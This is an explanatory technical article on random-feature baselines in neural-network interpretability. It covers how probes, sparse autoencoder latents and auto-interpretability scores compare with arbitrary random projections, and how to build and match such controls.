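# Random-feature baselines: testing whether learned units in a neural network carry more signal than arbitrary projections

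## Activations, units and the need for a comparison

In interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, a random-feature baseline is the score that arbitrarily chosen parts of a network get on a test designed for parts that researchers believe are meaningful. The baseline matters whenever someone claims that an internal quantity of a network "represents" a concept, such as legal language or the mood of a film review. The evidence is usually a measure of how accurately the quantity tracks the concept, or of how well a language model can predict from a short description when the quantity will be high. Arbitrary quantities from the same network often score fairly well on these measures too.

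### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list, of length d, is called the activation, or hidden state. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, d is 2,304.

A neuron is one entry in the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers whose architecture gives individual entries a special role, for instance by setting each negative entry to zero (an operation called ReLU). In other layers, individual entries have no special role, and a concept may lie along any direction, meaning any vector of length one in the same space as the activations. The projection, or dot product, of an activation onto a direction is the single number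 obtained by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose that d = 3, and that a report of a court case has the activation (2, −1, 3) and a recipe has (1, 4, −0.5). The first neuron's value is 2 for the report and 1 for the recipe. Along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the report projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 and the recipe to 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2, so the rule "call a text legal if its projection exceeds 2" sorts both texts correctly. A direction chosen without looking at any text can work just as well. Along (0.36, 0.48, −0.8), the report projects to −2.16 and the recipe to 2.68, so the rule "call a text legal if its projection is negative" also sorts both correctly. Two texts are far too few to test anything, but the same problem occurs in milder form with thousands.

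Here, "unit" means anything that turns an activation into one number, whether a neuron, a direction or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term in work on image recognition and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The paper's probes were linear, meaning that the score for each class is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. For a yes-or-no property, such a probe amounts to a learned direction with a threshold.

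A probe's accuracy is harder to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" Alain and Bengio had already met this problem when they attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Although the network's weights were random, the probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2% from the lower layers to the higher ones. Someone who saw only the 2% might have concluded that the network had learned a lot about digits.

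### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation for such neurons, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When features were present most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because a reading along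 one direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. Interference stays low when features are rare, since they seldom occur together. Large spaces also help, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, even though only d directions can be exactly perpendicular.

This is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons with mixed responses do not prove it, because a rotation alone can produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If perpendicular feature directions do not line up with the neurons, each neuron responds to several features even though none of the features overlap.

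If the hypothesis is right, the directions have to be found. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation h into a code z and then rebuilds h from the code:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E is the encoder, D the decoder, and b and c are constants that the SAE also learns. The code is longer than the activation, but most of its entries are zero for any given token. Each entry is a latent. The latent's row in E determines when it fires, and its column in D is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

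loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and it pushes latents towards zero, more strongly when λ is larger. Some later designs drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of latents to fire. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

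Researchers commonly judge the reconstruction by its explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean. A value of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always predicting the mean. Neither this measure nor the loss depends on whether the code matches concepts. Researchers hope that an accurate, sparse code will align with the network's real features, but this has to be tested separately.

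### Scoring a unit by its description

An SAE can have a hundred thousand latents or more, too many for people to inspect, so auto-interpretability scoring uses language models instead. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed the method for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a GPT-2 neuron was active and had it write a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

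Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough for SAEs. They record when each latent fires over 10 million tokens of text. They then give a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the latent fires, and the model describes what the excerpts have in common. A scoring model receives this description with new excerpts, only some of which activate the latent. In "detection", it identifies the activating excerpts. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and it judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. Because a latent fires on very little text, Paulo and colleagues consider predicting whether it fires more important than predicting exactly how strongly.

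A high score means that the description fits the unit's firing. As Shi and colleagues note, it does not show that the network uses the unit. An untrained unit could also score highly, since a random direction that happened to respond to semicolons would be very easy to describe.

### 69% compared with what?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents legal subject matter. The researcher collects texts, half of them about law, and searches a layer's SAE for the latent that best separates the two halves. On 1,000 new texts, again half about law, this latent classifies 69% correctly. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the latent's score is about twelve standard deviations above chance, too high to be explained by lucky guessing.

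The researcher now replaces the learned latents with an equal number of random directions, each set to fire as often as a learned latent does. The search runs again on the same texts, and the best random unit classifies 67% of the new texts correctly. This accounts for 17 of the 19 points by which the learned latent beat guessing. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the remaining two points could be noise. The comparison with 50% showed that this layer carries information related to law and that a search through many units will find some of it. But the claim was about one particular unit, so that unit's accuracy should be compared with 67%.

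These figures are invented, but real ones are similar. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well the single best latent predicts a concept. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72, and SAEs with their encoder or decoder held at or near random starting values scored 0.69.

A random-feature baseline can help to separate three things that a raw score runs together:

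- **Structure the network learned.** In training, the network may have formed an internal quantity for legal subject matter, one that would register a contract dispute even in a text free of legal vocabulary.
- **Structure already in the input.** Legal texts are full of words like "court" and "plaintiff". Different words produce different activations in any network, trained or not, so that even arbitrary units will respond somewhat differently to the two kinds of text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this the main objection to guessing as a baseline, because guessing cannot tell what the model computed from what the text supplied.
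- **Skill supplied by the probe or the scorer.** A probe with many adjustable weights can memorise its training examples, and a capable language model can make good predictions from a vague description. Belinkov describes a check for memorising in which researchers give the probe randomly assigned labels and see how well it does on those.

How well a baseline separates them depends on what the researcher randomizes. In the law example, the random directions are still applied to activations from a trained network. The near-tie is therefore evidence against the latent being special, but it doesn't show whether the network learned anything about law.

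*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example answers, changes activations by more than the ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers first detected this change using a trained SAE with 32,768 latents. They detected it again when they replaced the latents with 32,768 random directions, of which about 50 were active at a time, as in the SAE. They kept the finding about fine-tuning but gave up the idea that it was evidence about SAE latents.

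### Older controls of the same kind

Medicine has long used this kind of comparison. Patients who take an inert pill often improve, so a drug trial tests whether patients on the drug improve more than patients given a placebo under the same conditions. The permutation test is the statistical counterpart. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels in the data, which destroys any real relationship, reruns the whole analysis each time, and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. If k of B random repetitions match or beat the real score, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1). If the researcher in the law example drew 99 random sets of directions and the best unit in 20 of them reached 69% or more, the p-value would be 21/100, or 0.21, which is weak evidence for the learned latent.

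In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain responses using a standard analysis. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after this study, but treats the error as the easy case because a routine correction removes it. A harder problem is an effect that is much larger than chance would predict but typical of a randomised network.

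In AI, the best-known early controls concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes two such controls by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. They first replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that explains what a network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

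Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to each pixel, passed the test, as did GradCAM. Their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, still produced almost the same maps. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves neither a network nor training data. For other methods, the result depended on how one compared the maps. Integrated gradients, for example, still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original, a change that people judging by eye would have missed.

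The result of the weight test also depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. Both methods highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. When an image contains a single object, a map of its outline can look right whatever the weights are, so a failed check may reflect the test images as much as the method.

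## Why arbitrary projections already carry signal

In the law example, the best of many random directions classified 67% of new texts correctly. Random directions can do this because a projection mixes the entries of an activation without erasing the differences between texts. The scores of random units then depend mainly on how many units a test combines and how many candidates it selects from.

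### Distances survive random projection

A few hundred random units together preserve most of the geometry of a set of activations. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984, makes this precise. It states that any n points fit into a space of far fewer dimensions with every distance between two points nearly unchanged, and that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give an explicit number. For any error ε between 0 and 1,

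k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions are enough for a map f that satisfies, for every pair of points u and v,

(1 − ε) ‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖u − v‖²

The map projects the points onto k random dimensions and multiplies the result by √(d/k) to restore the lost length.

For 10,000 activations and ε = 0.5, the formula gives k of about 442. The error applies to squared distances, so the distances themselves shrink by at most 29% and grow by at most 22%. The formula does not depend on the original dimension d, and a million activations would need only 663 dimensions. Keeping the squared distances of 10,000 points within 10% takes about 7,900 dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304, so the lemma does not guarantee any reduction at that precision.

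The proof uses the fact that the squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so k randomly chosen dimensions out of d hold k/d of the squared length on average. Dasgupta and Gupta show that the actual share rarely strays far from this average. For any one pair among n points, the distortion exceeds ε with probability at most 2/n². Since there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair fails is below 1, so some projection must work for all of them. This only guarantees that such a projection exists, and a researcher who draws just one will want better odds. By the same inequalities, using 50% more dimensions (663 instead of 442) reduces the chance of any failure among 10,000 points to at most 1 in 10,000.

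Projecting activations onto several hundred random directions roughly preserves the distances between them. If legal texts and recipes form well-separated clusters in the original activations, they remain separated after the projection, and a nearest-neighbour classifier will still do well. High accuracy from a probe on these projections is evidence that the clusters exist, but it provides no evidence about the directions themselves.

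### When a tie is certain

With d or more random directions, the activation can be recovered exactly. Suppose that d = 2 and that two units compute y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. Neither unit equals an entry of the activation, but together they determine both entries, since h₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and h₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/2. A probe that computes y₁ + 2y₂ from the units therefore gives the same output as one that computes 3h₁ − h₂ from the activation.

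The same holds in any dimension. If the random directions are the rows of a matrix R, the units' values are y = R h. When R has at least d rows, they span the whole d-dimensional space with probability one, because a random direction has zero probability of lying in the subspace spanned by fewer than d others. Every linear probe w·h + b on the activations then equals some probe v·y + b on the random units, where v solves Rᵀv = w, and every probe on the random units equals one on the activations. An unregularised probe therefore reaches the same minimum training loss on either set of inputs.

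Most researchers regularise their probes. A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the loss to discourage large weights. If R is a rotation (its rows are d perpendicular unit vectors), the twin probe's weights are v = R w. Rotations preserve length, so the penalty is the same and the two fitted probes make identical predictions. Independently drawn directions are only nearly perpendicular, so they change the penalty somewhat. For 73,728 suitably scaled random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the penalty for any given classifier is between about 0.7 and 1.5 times its value on the raw activations, by standard results on random matrices.

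Unlike a ridge penalty, an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, is sensitive to rotation. It favours classifiers that use few units, and a rotation can turn one large weight into thousands of small ones. Ng (2004) showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that when most inputs are irrelevant, the number of training examples that L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. Ng also proved a lower bound on the examples needed by methods that are unaffected by rotation, including ridge-penalised probes. If a learned dictionary assigned legal subject matter to a single latent, an L1 probe could exploit this with little data, whereas in a random dictionary the same information would be spread over a huge number of units.

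A dense probe on all the linear units performs the same as one on an equal number of random projections, however good the learned directions are. A random baseline for these units is therefore informative only when the test uses them one at a time, in small sets, or under a rule that rewards sparsity.

### The best of 73,728 random directions

Tests of single units usually begin with a search, and this is where random units are most likely to do well. Let u be the direction along which the average legal text differs from the average non-legal text, and let r be a random direction, both of length one. Their dot product is then the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine averages zero, and by the k/d rule with k = 1 its square averages 1/d, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 2,304, this is 1/48, or about 0.021, and the average absolute cosine is about 0.017.

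To turn cosines into accuracies, suppose that:

- the two classes are equally common, and their averages lie 10 standard deviations apart along u;
- the variation within each class is Gaussian and equally large in every direction;
- each unit's threshold lies midway between the two class averages.

Along r, the distance between the averages shrinks to 10 times the cosine c, while the variation within each class stays the same. The unit's accuracy is therefore

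accuracy = Φ(10c / 2) = Φ(5c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The direction u itself has c = 1 and makes less than one error in a million. A typical random direction has c = 0.017 and classifies 53% correctly.

The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents. The largest of 73,728 draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a cosine of 0.09 and an accuracy of 67%. The same calculation for other numbers of directions shows how slowly the score rises:

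| Random directions searched | Largest cosine with u | Accuracy of the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.052 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 63% |
| 73,728 | 0.090 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.101 | 69% |

To expect a single direction that reaches 75%, one would have to search more than 20 billion.

None of these directions is close to the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random directions having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They also warn that a dictionary's size alone can inflate sparse-probing scores, because some of its many latents will correlate with any concept. Both points hold in the example, where the best random direction is almost perpendicular to u but still scores 17 points above guessing. Most of that gain comes from the first thousand directions, so the size of the dictionary matters less than the distance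 between the classes. If the class averages were 4 standard deviations apart instead of 10, a probe along u would still be 98% accurate, but the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only 57%. At 20 standard deviations, the best random direction would reach 82%.

The formula also gives a latent's cosine with u from its score. Under the same assumptions, the learned latent that scored 69% in the law example would have a cosine of about 0.10, barely more than the best random direction. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 would score above 99%.

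This effect persists on new texts because nearly every random direction carries a little information, and the search picks one that carries more than most. If none of the directions carried any information, the winner's score would be due to luck and would fall back to 50% on new texts. When there are few texts to search on, luck does play a part, and the chosen direction scores somewhat below the table's figures.

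### When some directions vary more than others

The calculation assumed equal variation in every direction, which real activations do not have. More generally, if D is the distance between the class averages and s is the standard deviation within a class along the random direction, the accuracy is Φ(Dc / 2s). For most random directions, s² is close to the average variance over all d dimensions, regardless of the variance along u.

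The spread of activations in directions other than u can raise or lower the baseline. With D still 10 and the standard deviation along u still 1, increasing the standard deviation elsewhere from 1 to 2 lowers the best score among the 73,728 random directions from 67% to 59%, because variation unrelated to law obscures the difference. Reducing it to 0.25 raises the best score to 96%, and a typical random direction then scores 63%. The baseline changes even though a probe along u is almost perfect in all three cases, so a random baseline measured on one layer or model cannot be used for another.

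A single direction can account for much of the variance in a language model's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes that can show how this direction affects text-classification tasks such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. One probe uses the full activation, another uses the activation with its direction of greatest variance removed, and a third uses that direction alone. Another uses 20 randomly chosen active SAE latents, with results averaged over five selections. If the dominant direction alone scored about as well as the latents, it would be enough to explain their score.

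Researchers can also draw random units that favour the directions in which activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues did this by sampling directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and compared it with sampling evenly from all directions. For one type of SAE with a fixed random decoder, matching the covariance raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. With a fixed random encoder, it lowered explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11, probably because many units then responded to the same few dominant directions. For their main comparisons, they used whichever method worked better for each baseline, which is fairer because a learned dictionary should have to beat a good random one.

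### Random units that are not linear

SAE latents pass their projections through a function such as ReLU, so the argument about certain ties no longer applies to them. A linear probe on random units with such a function can even outperform one on the raw activations. Suppose the task is to recognise strongly opinionated film reviews, whether favourable or hostile, and the activations contain a direction that runs from hostile to favourable. A linear probe on the activations has only one threshold along this direction, so if it separates the favourable reviews from the rest, it groups the hostile ones with the lukewarm ones. Two ReLU units that point in opposite directions can separate both kinds of opinionated review from the lukewarm ones, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which is large at both ends. A large random collection contains units that point partly in each direction, and a linear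 probe can add their outputs.

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) turned this idea into a practical method. Each unit computes a wave, cos(ω·x + b), from the input x, with ω and b drawn at random. If two inputs x and y are close together, most of the waves have similar values for both. The product of the two values, averaged over many units and suitably scaled, approximates exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). This is a measure of similarity used by kernel machines, which are classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. The random units therefore approximately preserve a nonlinear measure of similarity, just as random projections approximately preserve distance.

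Only the final linear layer needs training. On a dataset of 32,000 examples with 123 inputs each, a model with 500 random Fourier features had a test error of 14.9% and took 9 seconds, while an exact kernel machine had an error of 15.1% and took 7 minutes. Accuracy also depends on the kind of random feature. On forest cover data, 5,000 random Fourier features gave an error of 11.6%, while features that recorded which cell of a random grid an input fell into gave 2.2%, the same as the kernel machine.

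A follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), extends the method to almost any nonlinear unit with bounded values. The procedure draws K units at random and fits only the weights with which they enter a sum. With m training examples, the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to

1/√m + 1/√K

so quadrupling the number of random units halves the second term. "Best achievable" here refers to functions that place no great weight on units unlikely to come up in the draw. A function that depends on one very specific unit falls outside this guarantee.

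The experiments compared random units with AdaBoost, an algorithm that selects units one at a time to correct the remaining errors. Each unit checked whether one input was above a threshold. AdaBoost reached good accuracy with few units. The random method needed more, but with enough units it was almost as accurate, and it was ten to a thousand times faster. Choosing units carefully mattered most when there were few, so a comparison that allows thousands of units per concept can hide an advantage of learned units.

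If a probe on SAE latents beats a linear probe on raw activations, the improvement may come from the ReLU rather than the learned directions. A suitable control would apply the same ReLU to random projections of the activations, with the same proportion of units firing.

### Fitting any labels at all

With few enough examples, a linear probe can fit even labels that describe nothing real. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) worked out how few examples this requires. There are 2ᴺ ways to give each of N points in d dimensions one of two labels. Suppose the points are in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Let C(N, d) be the number of labelings for which some plane through the origin perfectly separates the two classes.

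Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof by adding one point at a time. For each labeling of the first N points that a plane can separate, there are two possibilities. If one of the separating planes passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, and both labels are possible. Otherwise only one label is possible. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so both labels are possible in C(N, d − 1) cases. This gives

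C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and, after repeated substitution,

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

Four points in two dimensions, for example, have 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labelings out of 16.

When N is at most d, every labeling is separable. At N = 2d, the sum contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so exactly half of all labelings are separable. In high dimensions the change around this point is abrupt. With activations of 2,304 entries, a linear probe can fit about 99.9% of all labelings of 4,400 examples, half of those of 4,608 examples, and only 0.3% of those of 4,800. (A probe's constant term acts as one extra dimension and moves the midpoint to 4,610.)

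We should therefore expect a probe trained on 4,000 texts to classify all of them correctly, whether or not the network has learned the property. Accuracy on new texts is more informative, because merely memorising the training labels does not help the probe classify them. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) gives a formula for how often the training examples determine the label of a new point. For a random separable labeling of 4,608 points in 2,304 dimensions, the formula implies that the labels of about 98% of new points are undetermined, because some planes that fit the training data perfectly put the point in one class and others put it in the other.

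Adding linear random units does not let a probe fit more labelings. The vector of 73,728 projections of a 2,304-dimensional activation always lies in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, so these vectors are not in general position. With nonlinear units, the vectors can lie outside that subspace. The number of examples a probe can fit then depends on the number of units, and a dense probe on 73,728 latents might fit random labels for as many as 147,456 examples.

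### What a random projection looks like

Random units can match learned ones in accuracy, but their values are usually distributed differently. *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. A random projection adds up thousands of entries with random weights, and sums of many small contributions tend towards a bell curve even when the contributions do not follow one. The 1984 result describes the limit as the numbers of points and dimensions both grow, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for fixed numbers of each.

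A unit that tracks a rare concept should be close to zero on most tokens and far from zero on a few. Kurtosis measures this as the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. A unit that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98.

The comparison between learned units and random projections has to use values from before any threshold, since a threshold makes every unit sparse. A Gaussian projection that fires only above 2.33 standard deviations fires on 1% of tokens, but it exceeds the threshold by only about a third of a standard deviation on average. A rare concept could push a unit much further. Heavy tails can also come from differences in the length of activation vectors. If some vectors are much longer than others, a random projection follows a mixture of narrow and wide bell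 curves, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Researchers should therefore measure the kurtosis of random directions on the same activations instead of assuming it is 3.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, apply the same idea to a network's weights. They multiply a neuron's output weights by the matrix that converts activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then calculate the kurtosis of these scores. High kurtosis means that the neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and hardly affects the others. Among neurons that earlier research had found to encode a single concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly sampled neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison neurons were also trained, so this test is more demanding than a comparison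 with random directions. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, which supports the view that it reflects something learned.

A search for heavy tails needs its own control because it can succeed on noise. For up to d linearly independent activations, even if they are random, there is always a direction along which all but one have a projection of zero. Avrahamy and colleagues rotate a neuron's weights to find directions with high kurtosis, but they evaluate those directions with a separate test. A language model writes texts that match a direction's description and texts that do not, and the direction passes if the matching texts activate the original neuron significantly more. Across two models and four layers, the average pass rate was between 46% and 71%, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

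## What is made random, and which claim that tests

Every random-feature baseline replaces one part of an experiment with something arbitrary and keeps the rest. If the score barely changes, the replaced part contributed little to it. The part the researcher replaces therefore determines which claim a similar score undermines.

| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys | Claim that a tie undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
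| Random direction, drawn evenly (isotropic) | The trained network's activations | Any relation between the direction and the data | This unit tracks the concept better than an arbitrary direction |
| Random direction with the activations' covariance | The activations, and the tendency to point where they vary most | The direction's relation to the concept | The unit does more than read high-variance directions |
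| Random rotation of the neurons | All distances, angles and linear information | The special role of individual entries | Single neurons are natural units |
| Random dictionary | The activations, the number of units and their sparsity | The directions that the SAE learned | Training the SAE found better units |
| Random draw from the learned units | The trained dictionary | The pairing of unit and concept | This latent in particular belongs to this concept |
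| Untrained network | Architecture, inputs and method of analysis | The learned weights | Training produced the structure |
| Random labels | Activations and probe | The relation between labels and inputs | The probe reads the property instead of memorising examples |

### Directions, rotations and draws from a dictionary

To draw an isotropic direction, a researcher takes d numbers from a standard normal distribution and divides the vector by its length. To match the covariance of real activations, the researcher draws from a normal distribution fitted to them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) fitted such a distribution to 32,000 activations. Subtracting one randomly chosen activation from another is even simpler, since such differences inherit the covariance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls this its most stringent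 baseline. Researchers often build a concept direction by subtracting an activation without the concept from one with it, and the random version differs only in that the pairs have no concept in common.

The activations in the pair should not include the one under study. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that a step from an activation towards another random activation partly cancels the original. It is unfair to compare such a step with directions that lack this cancelling component, so the paper builds its improved baselines only from other activations.

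A random rotation baseline multiplies every activation vector by the same random rotation matrix and treats the entries of the result as if they were neurons. This baseline is useful only if rotation can change the score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which rotation could change only one of the two scores. The study fitted linear maps between the activations of language models and accepted a map if either its R² (the share of variance it predicted) or linear CKA (a common measure of similarity between two sets of activations) exceeded 0.5. Adding a random rotation to a map lowered its R² to about −0.96, far worse than predicting the mean, but left CKA unchanged because the CKA formula does not involve the map. The test accepted 12 of 20 deliberately meaningless maps.

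A random dictionary replaces all the learned units at once. Korznikov and colleagues tested a partial version, in which they froze parts of each SAE at random values and trained the rest.

Controls can also be drawn at random from the learned units, which leaves the trained dictionary unchanged. The same *Null Controls* study trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. It then removed each latent's contribution from the activations and tested whether this harmed predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. Of 405 strongly associated latents, 45% passed. Other latents from the same SAE, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different labels, passed only 0.5% of the time when tested on the same tokens. Because both groups came from the same SAE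 and were similarly active, the gap is good evidence that the labels carried information about the latents' effects. However, the controls could not share the tested latent's label, so the 0.5% does not measure how often a second latent for the same token would pass.

### Whether training mattered

In the law example, the best latent reached 69% and the best random direction 67%, but this near-tie doesn't show whether training mattered, because the random directions were also applied to learned activations. The formula from the previous section gives 67% for the best of 73,728 random directions when the averages of the two classes lie 10 standard deviations apart. That distance could come from training or from the different words in the two kinds of text. If the averages were also 10 standard deviations apart in an untrained network of the same shape, its best random direction would reach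 67% too, and training would have added nothing that this test can detect. If they were only 2 apart, its best random direction would reach 54%, and training would have made legal subject matter prominent enough for even arbitrary directions to detect it.

Replacing the trained network with an untrained one does not test whether the latent is better than an arbitrary direction. A score of 69% in the trained network against 54% in the untrained one would show that training mattered, but an arbitrary direction in the trained network might score just as high. Someone who claims that training gave the network a unit for law needs to compare the latent with both an untrained network and arbitrary directions in the trained one.

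*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options for an "untrained" network, including full randomization, randomizing only some blocks of layers, and partly trained checkpoints. If the researcher keeps the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and randomizes the later layers, "court" and "plaintiff" may already lie close together. A trained network can beat this baseline only through something its later layers learned, whereas it can beat a fully random network through good embeddings alone.

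A network trained on a different task is a stricter control, because it also has whatever training produces in general. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied small networks that learn to solve differential equations from physics. For each equation, they ran the same analysis on the trained network, five untrained networks, and networks trained on other equations. One was the Burgers equation, which describes a fluid in which shock waves can form. A linear probe on the network trained to solve it recovered the equation's diffusion term with an R² of 0.66. For 95% of the comparison networks, the R² was below 0.08. The network thus acquired the diffusion term from training on this equation in particular.

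Shuffling each physical quantity's values across space and time would have made the test much too easy to pass. The quantities vary smoothly, as do the outputs of almost any network, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Every quantity in Patil and colleagues' data easily passed such a test. Random labels are better suited to checking the probe itself, which is the purpose of the control tasks that Belinkov reviews.

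### Matching

Random units should differ from the learned ones only in the property being tested. Any other difference can make the learned units look better than they are or hide a real advantage.

**Norm.** When researchers add a vector to a network's activations, a longer vector usually changes the output more. A learned vector twice as long as the random ones could therefore have a larger effect just because of its length. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) kept the lengths equal to within 0.1%. When a language model had failed on an altered input, moving the activation halfway back to its value on the clean input rescued 51% of failures, while random steps of the same length rescued under 3%. Norm can matter for probes too. With a ridge penalty, a unit whose values are half as large needs twice the weight, which incurs four times the penalty, so random units with values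 scaled too small will seem less informative than they are.

**Firing frequency.** Suppose that half of the texts are legal and that a latent fires on 15% of all texts, every one of them legal. Labeling a text legal only when the latent fires gives the right answer for 65% of texts, because this rule misses the other legal ones. Random directions with freely chosen thresholds can reach 67%, so they beat the latent even though it fires only on legal texts. If the random units each fire on only 1% of texts, the comparison favors the learned latent instead. Those units cannot exceed 51%, even if every text they fire on is legal. A learned latent that fires on 15% of texts would beat them with 53%, even if only 60% of the texts it fires on are legal.

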